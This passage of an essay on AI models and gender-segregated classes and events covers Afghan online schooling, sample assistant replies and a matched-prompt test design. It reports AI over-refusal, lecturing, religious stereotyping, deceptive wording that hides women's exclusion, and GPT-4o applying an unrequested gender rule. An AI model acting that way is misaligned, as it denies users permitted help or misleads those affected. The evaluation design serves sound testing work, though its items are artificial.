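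The largest programmes avoid live classes. SOLAx sends short lessons over WhatsApp, which students can follow whenever they have a phone and a connection. KabulNow's *Online Learning Cannot Replace Classrooms for Afghan Girls, Shabana Basij-Rasikh Says* (2026) reports that SOLAx has more than 40,000 students, 85% of them in Afghanistan. But enrolment can be much higher than attendance. Flying Wings, another of the schools Reid describes, had 500 students in its first year but attendance of only 20 to 25%, which rose to 65% after it gave students and teachers a crash course in the technology.

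All of these programmes are fragile. The Taliban cut off the internet nationwide from 29 September to 1 October 2025, according to Project Syndicate's *Afghanistan’s Ban on Girls’ Education Goes Online* (2025). A teacher writing in JURIST's *Between Taliban Bans and Vanishing Aid* (2026) reports that online and hidden classes are closing for lack of money.

Setarah's class is hard to reconcile with the belief that segregation always harms women. Her only alternative is no class at all, so she is plainly better off with this one. Critics can accept that and still object to segregation where women have other choices. Setarah benefits from the teaching, and nobody has shown that she would benefit less if a few boys joined the call.

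Afghanistan's recent history is poor support for the argument, which some defenders might make, that separation is what allows girls to be educated in a conservative society. After the Taliban returned to power in 2021, universities taught women in separate classes and gave them separate entrances. In December 2022 the government barred women from universities anyway, and its higher education minister gave the mixing of men and women as a reason.

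Shabana Basij-Rasikh, who co-founded the school behind SOLAx, told KabulNow that online education "should never excuse what is happening inside Afghanistan". An assistant can respect that and still readily help an exiled teacher plan a women-only course, because the Taliban are to blame for the ban on girls' schooling and the course works against it. The plan should allow for shared phones and lost signals, with lessons short enough to download. Reid reports that the authorities have arrested and tortured people who run such schools, so the plan should also let students use nicknames and keep no class list that would identify them. If a Taliban ministry wanted similar lessons as a permanent replacement for girls' schools, the assistant should decline, because the plan would help the ministry defend the ban.

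### Sixty students, 24 requests

Suppose a British college runs a ten-week online bookkeeping course for 60 adults, 34 women and 26 men. Each week has an hour of explanation and an hour of exercises in groups of six. On the registration form, 24 of the women ask for a women-only session. The college could run a parallel class for them, or teach everybody together and give the 24 women their own breakout rooms for the exercises.

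| | Parallel class | Separate breakout rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching hours over ten weeks | 40 | 20, or 30 with a second tutor |
| Tutor's time with each group per week | 15 minutes in the women's class, 10 in the mixed class | 6 minutes, or 12 with a second tutor |
| Same teacher | Only if the teacher can give every session twice | Yes, for the explanation, and tutors can visit every room |
| Same examination | Yes, if both classes sit it at the same time | Yes |
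| Freedom to switch | Depends on being free at the other time | A woman can pick a different room each week |

The parallel class gives students more of the teacher's attention, but it doubles the cost. If the college can pay for only 20 hours, each class gets half the teaching, and the 36 students who never asked for separation lose as much teaching as the 24 who did. The women's class is also smaller, so its groups get more of the tutor's time, and the college should correct that imbalance.

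A parallel class also changes the mixed one. Women make up 57% of the whole course, but once 24 move to the parallel class, the other ten are only 28% of those who remain. A woman who chose mixed company may not have expected to be so outnumbered. If the course uses breakout rooms instead, all the women can stay for the explanation. For the exercises, the assistant can put two of the ten women in each of five mixed rooms, so that none is the only woman in her room. That leaves one room of six men, and the assistant can rotate the men in it each week.

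Breakout rooms are therefore the better default, but they won't suit a woman who doesn't want to share a call with men at all. The assistant should suggest asking the 24 whether they mind the shared hour or only the group work. If three or four mind the shared hour, they can watch a recording of it, send in questions and join a women's group for the exercises through a separate link. If most of the 24 mind it, they would be learning mainly from recordings, so the college should find the money for a parallel class.

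The college also needs a legal reason for keeping men out of the women's rooms. Under Al-Hijrah's reasoning, a man can complain that he has lost something because of his sex, even if the mixed rooms are just as good. British law allows positive action to meet a group's particular needs or overcome a disadvantage. Women are the majority on this course, so the college can't claim that too few enrol, but it might show that some women would otherwise not attend or speak. It should get advice on that before it advertises the rooms.

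Every student should take the same exam at the same time, and the markers shouldn't know who was in which room. Anything the teacher tells one group about the exam should go to everyone in writing. The certificate shouldn't mention that the classes were separate, since an employer might take "women's class" to mean an easier one. A woman who wants to change rooms partway through the course should be able to do so without giving a reason, and the assistant shouldn't report the change to a relative who is paying her fees.

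## Wording the reply and testing the assistant

The bookkeeping college and the bride with 220 guests both want a plan, and an assistant's reply should usually be that plan with very little attached. It can work down this list and stop at the first choice that fits:

1. Do the job.
2. Do the job and add a practical or legal note, if the note could change the plan.
3. Ask one question, if the answer would change the work.
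4. Help with part of the request and tell the user what is missing.
5. Refuse.

If a bride plans to divide the hall with a curtain, the assistant should warn her about blocking fire exits, because she may move the curtain in response. It shouldn't remind her that some people object to separate seating, since she already knows that and the reminder won't change her plans. The assistant should rarely refuse, but it should decline to plan the wedding of a woman who has refused to marry, because no part of that job is harmless.

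Askell and Carlsmith list faults that this order helps to avoid, such as moralising to someone who didn't ask for ethical guidance, or assuming bad intent without good reason. They also object to a watered-down answer that hides what it leaves out. If an assistant silently drops a line from an invitation, for example, the organiser may send 300 copies before noticing. Claude may decline part of a task without giving its reasons, but it should be open about holding back, like a "transparent conscientious objector".

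*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes a rule from OpenAI's Model Spec that a refusal should typically be one sentence and never preachy. That length is about right for an outright refusal, but a reply that offers partial help needs to be a little longer, because the user has to know what is missing and what would work instead.

### Replies to four requests

The bride has 104 male guests, 116 female guests and tables of ten. She wants the men on the left, the women on the right and both sets of parents near the front. The assistant can do the job and add one note:

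> Here's a first draft. The men have tables 1 to 11 on the left and the women have tables 12 to 23 on the right, with an aisle between them. Both fathers are at table 1 and both mothers at table 12, next to the stage. If any of the women plan to uncover their hair, you'll need a full curtain instead of the aisle, and each side will need its own fire exits. If you send me a floor plan, I can check the doors.

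The reply doesn't mention religion, because she didn't.

The secretary of a British student society wants a room layout and a registration form for a talk that is open to the whole campus, with men and women apart. Here the assistant needs an answer before it can finish:

> I've drawn two blocks side by side, each with its own microphone. Before I write the form, will there be a mixed section? I recommend one, because separate seating at an open talk in Britain is probably unlawful unless people really can choose where to sit. The form would then offer all three sections, with none preselected.

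If the user answers that all men and women must sit separately, the assistant can still write a form that collects names and access needs, and tell them that it has left out the requirement to sit separately.

An office manager is organising a training day for 60 staff. The men will learn a new sales system in the main session while the women attend a wellness workshop, and the manager wants the women's invitation to blame limited space. The assistant should help with part of this:

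> I've written the programme and one invitation for all 60 staff. I haven't kept the women out of the main session or told them that space is limited. Excluding them would deny them training that the men get, which is likely to be illegal. If the room is too small, I can schedule the session twice, with men and women at both, and offer the workshop to everyone at another time.

A librarian in Britain wants a six-week coding class for 20 women who have never programmed:

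> Here's a plan with one two-hour class a week. Weeks 1 and 2 cover variables and loops, weeks 3 and 4 cover functions, and in weeks 5 and 6 everyone builds a small web page. The last half hour of each class is for working in pairs. Before you advertise, I suggest writing down why the class is for women only and checking the reason with whoever advises the library on equality law, since you'll be turning men away.

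The librarian's request needs a legal note more than the bride's does, because the class excludes men and the wedding admits everyone. An assistant that gave this note to a mosque but not to a library would treat the mosque unfairly.

### Imagining everyone who might ask

Askell and Carlsmith's exercise of imagining 1,000 people who send the same message helps with tone as well as with deciding whether to help. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a seating plan with men and women at separate tables, and ten of them want to push women to the back of a public event. If the assistant questions everyone's motives, it insults the other 990, and the ten can lie. It can instead draw the men's and women's tables side by side and mention the option of a mixed table, which helps nearly everyone, including some of the women at those ten events.

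Nearly everyone who would send the training-day message would mean to keep women out of the main session. But many would be junior staff passing on a director's instruction, so the reply explains the problem without accusing the manager of anything. Askell and Carlsmith likewise suggest declining without judgment when the person asking probably means no harm.

One weakness of the exercise is that the assistant has to guess who is in the crowd. A model that has picked up the idea that Muslim families coerce their daughters will predict more coercion among Muslim senders and treat them with more suspicion. Changing the religion in the message is a good check. If the imagined crowd looks more sinister when "church hall" is changed to "mosque", the model is relying on a stereotype.

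### What an operator may change

Many users will reach an assistant through an operator, such as a mosque's booking service or a hotel's events page. Askell and Carlsmith compare the operator to a business owner who takes on a worker from a staffing agency. The worker follows the owner's reasonable instructions without asking why, but the agency's rules come first. In one of their examples, an airline tells its assistant not to discuss the weather, presumably so that customers don't take its remarks as predictions of delays.

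A mosque may therefore have its assistant offer separate seating by default, call the sections "brothers" and "sisters", and decline to plan mixed receptions if the mosque doesn't host them. A hotel may limit its assistant to rooms, menus and prices so that it doesn't discuss what Jewish or Islamic law requires.

Askell and Carlsmith don't let operators turn Claude against its users. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should by default be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so a couple who want a mixed reception can look for another venue. It shouldn't tell a woman that the mixed section is full when there are empty seats. If a bride's life seems to be in danger, it should refer her to emergency services, even if the hotel has told it to discuss only bookings.

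Users often can't see the operator's instructions, so a refusal can confuse them. Suppose a venue tells its assistant to send all women to a side door by the bins, and the assistant won't do it. If a guest asks the way in and the assistant says it can't help with sex discrimination, she may be baffled or offended, because she doesn't know about the instruction. The assistant can just direct her to the main entrance.

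### How assistants go wrong

Over-refusal, or refusing a harmless request, is the easiest failure to spot. It often depends on a single word. An assistant might refuse to help with "a segregated wedding" but agree to help with "men's tables on the left, women's on the right", so a tester can expose the fault by trying both phrases.

Lecturing is a common way for advice to go wrong. The assistant gives the bride her plan, but only after a paragraph about equality or a reminder to respect all her guests. A tester can delete that passage and check whether she has lost anything she could use.

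An assistant may also guess the user's religion. If a user asks for separate tables for men and women, it might suggest a halal menu and a break for prayers, even though the user is an Orthodox Jew or the secretary of a golf club. Even if the guess is correct, the suggestions may not suit the user, because Muslim couples want very different things from one another. The assistant can ask about food, as a caterer would ask any client.

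Uneven treatment is harder to see, since each reply may look reasonable alone. For example, an assistant might give the organiser of a women-only yoga retreat a cheerful itinerary and a packing list, but give the organiser of a Muslim women's weekend an itinerary and ask whether the participants have freely agreed to attend. The tester has to compare the two replies to notice that only the Muslim organiser was asked this.

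An assistant can also be too obliging and present the exclusion of women as a logistical matter. For example, it might write that women will watch by video link "owing to limited capacity" when the user has mentioned 80 empty seats. It may even do this unprompted, changing "no women in the main session" to "two parallel tracks" because that sounds more professional. Askell and Carlsmith don't want Claude to produce deceptive documents, and this kind makes it harder for the women to object, since they don't know that anyone decided to exclude them. A tester who only counts refusals would record this reply as a success.

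### What researchers have measured

Nobody appears to have published a test of how assistants handle requests for gender-segregated events. The closest studies are about refusals, cultural norms and stereotypes, and most used models that companies have since replaced.

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, gave 16 small and medium-sized open models harmless tasks, such as rating how polite a text was, and told them to answer as a particular kind of person. On average, the models refused 8.33% of the time as a Muslim and 5.62% as a Christian. The choice of model mattered far more. When the task was to rate offensive text, one version of Llama 2 refused 87% of the time and one version of Qwen2.5 never did. The persona also had less effect on more capable models. Because the models were playing Muslims, these results may not show how often they would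 refuse to help Muslim users.

*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models refused harmful requests most often when the target was Jewish or Muslim. Those refusals were right, but many of the people who want gender-segregated weddings are Jewish or Muslim, so it would be worth checking whether models are also more cautious with harmless requests involving these groups.

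Existing over-refusal tests probably won't reveal this. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes sending six models 5,914 harmless prompts from such tests and calls the classic sets "close to saturated", meaning they leave little room to tell current models apart. Testers therefore need new prompts.

In *FanarGuard*, Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025) present a filter that scores Arabic and English replies for safety and for fit with Arab cultural norms. They also assembled 1,008 questions on sensitive norms, many from conversations in which users had complained about an answer. Three annotators then scored 1,448 replies, including some written by people, from 1 to 5, and gave 363 of them (25%) less than 3. The share scoring below 3 was between 30% and 37% for general-purpose models and about 20% for two models adapted to Arab culture.

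These figures suggest that ordinary models often answer in ways that Arab users find alien, but they don't show whether the answers were fair to women. The project's list of topics includes male guardianship and women's education, but not segregated events. The AI judges that scored the training data used a rubric that also penalises replies for promoting views that conflict with regional values. Under that rubric, an assistant might lose marks for suggesting a mixed table, even if several guests wanted one.

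Rinki, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Purdah and Patriarchy*, studied tasks closer to event planning. They had one open model, mT0-xxl, write stories, descriptions of hobbies and to-do lists about Hindu and Muslim men and women in ten South Asian languages. They scored 100,800 outputs against a list of 923 words linked to local stereotypes, such as "chore" and "housewife". To-do lists were the most biased. In Indo-Aryan languages such as Hindi and Urdu, women's lists scored 0.307 and men's 0.043. A similar model asked to divide up the work for a wedding might give women all the cooking and cleaning without being told to.

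Hindu identities scored higher than Muslim ones, the reverse of what earlier studies in English had found. A tester who worked only in English could look for bias against the wrong group. Telling the model to remove the bias made no significant difference in the Indo-Aryan languages. The method is crude because it counts words regardless of context, including words with positive associations, but the gap between men's and women's to-do lists is still too large to ignore.

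Models can also give a sensible answer for a bad reason. Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, tested five models on taarof, a Persian form of politeness in which people may refuse an offer several times before accepting it. They wrote 450 scenarios and made 110 matched pairs that differed only in gender. In one scenario set in Iran, a woman offers to share her lunch with a colleague. Politely declining at first would be good taarof, but GPT-4o declined on the grounds that sharing food would be inappropriate, "especially given our genders". It applied a rule of gender separation that nobody had mentioned. The models also tended to assume that they were playing a man.

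Prompting the models in Persian raised their accuracy by 11 to 33 percentage points in situations where custom called for taarof. The language of a request can therefore change an assistant's answer considerably, even when the facts stay the same.

Developers' written rules are not good evidence of how their models behave either. Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers with 2,360 prompts based on rules from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and had AI judges decide whether each reply complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed Google's 64% of the time. Ahmed and colleagues report GPT-4.1's score on OpenAI's rules as 79% in one place and 74% in another. Claude models did poorly on OpenAI's rule about short, neutral refusals because their refusals were often long and could sound judgmental. Anthropic has since rewritten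 its constitution and replaced those models, so the scores are out of date, but testers can reuse the method.

### A test with matched prompts

Matched prompts are requests that are identical except for one detail. If an assistant consistently gives less help when that detail changes, the detail is probably the cause. A test of segregated events could start with one request, such as a seating plan for 120 people, and vary four details:

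| Detail | Versions | Should the amount of help change? |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | None named, Christian, Hindu, Jewish, Muslim | No |
| Host | Couple, congregation, student society, employer | Yes |
| Consent | Guests chose their sections, not mentioned, some women object | Yes |
| Language | Arabic, English, Hebrew, Urdu | No |

These details combine to make 240 versions of the request, minus a few that nobody would send. The answer should vary with who is hosting and whether the guests consent, so an assistant that answered every version the same way would fail the test. The assistant should be more careful with an employer whose female staff object than with a couple whose guests have chosen their own tables.

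A model may respond to a request in Arabic as if the event were in Cairo and apply different law, so every translation of a test prompt should name the same city. People who speak each language should write or check the prompts. Annotators who checked Fatehkia and colleagues' machine translations found that "euthanasia" had become "medical abortion". The English word "segregated" also has historical associations with race that its usual Hebrew or Urdu equivalent may not have.

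The same model can answer the same prompt differently on different days. For *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology prompts, researchers took 15 prompts that a model should refuse and ran each one five times. They expected a well-behaved model to refuse at least 95% of them. A test on segregated events also needs prompts that the assistant should refuse, such as a request for a script for stewards who will force women to the back. Without such prompts, an assistant that helps with everything would get a perfect score.

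Suppose testers send 200 prompts about Muslim events and 200 matched prompts about secular ones. The assistant refuses 16 of the Muslim versions (8%) and four of the secular ones (2%), a difference of six percentage points. The standard error of that difference is √(0.08 × 0.92/200 + 0.02 × 0.98/200), or about 2.2 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 10 points. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. With only 50 prompts in each group and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −2 to 14 points, and the testers couldn't rule out equal treatment.

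That calculation doesn't account for the pairing of Muslim and secular versions of each request. If the assistant refused both versions of three requests, it refused only the Muslim version of 13 and only the secular version of one. Comparing the pairs directly narrows the interval slightly, to between 2.4 and 9.6 points. However, running 40 prompts five times each doesn't produce 200 independent prompts, and testers who treat the runs as independent will be too confident in their result.

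### Grading the replies

Equal refusal rates for Muslim and secular hosts don't show that an assistant serves either group well. It might refuse 2% of both and give the rest the same plan, but add three paragraphs of warnings for the Muslim hosts. It might refuse 30% of both, which treats them equally but leaves many without help. Or it might help everyone but always seat the women where a pillar blocks their view. Graders therefore have to read the plans as well as count the refusals. They can record whether the assistant added an unrequested warning, guessed a religion, gave one side worse seats or left something out without saying so.

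AI judges can do some of this cheaply, but they shouldn't do all of it. In Fatehkia and colleagues' study, agreement among human annotators was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement, while agreement between AI judges and the humans was only 0.38. Ahmed and colleagues found that some AI judges were more lenient than others.

Human graders also have blind spots. Gohari Sadr and colleagues gave people some of the taarof scenarios. Where custom called for taarof, native Persian speakers responded appropriately 82% of the time and non-Iranians 42%. Each group had only 11 people, but the gap is large. A grader who has never been to a separate wedding may not notice that gaps in a curtain defeat its purpose. A religiously observant grader may be so used to seeing the women's section at the back that she doesn't mark it down.

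A good panel of graders would include Muslim and Orthodox Jewish women who like separate events, women who have left such communities, secular women and some men. Testers should hide the religion from graders where they can, so that loyalty or suspicion doesn't affect the scores. They should also publish each group's scores separately, because an average would hide disagreement between groups. For example, observant women might give a note about consent one out of five because they find it insulting, while women who have left might give it five because they once needed one.
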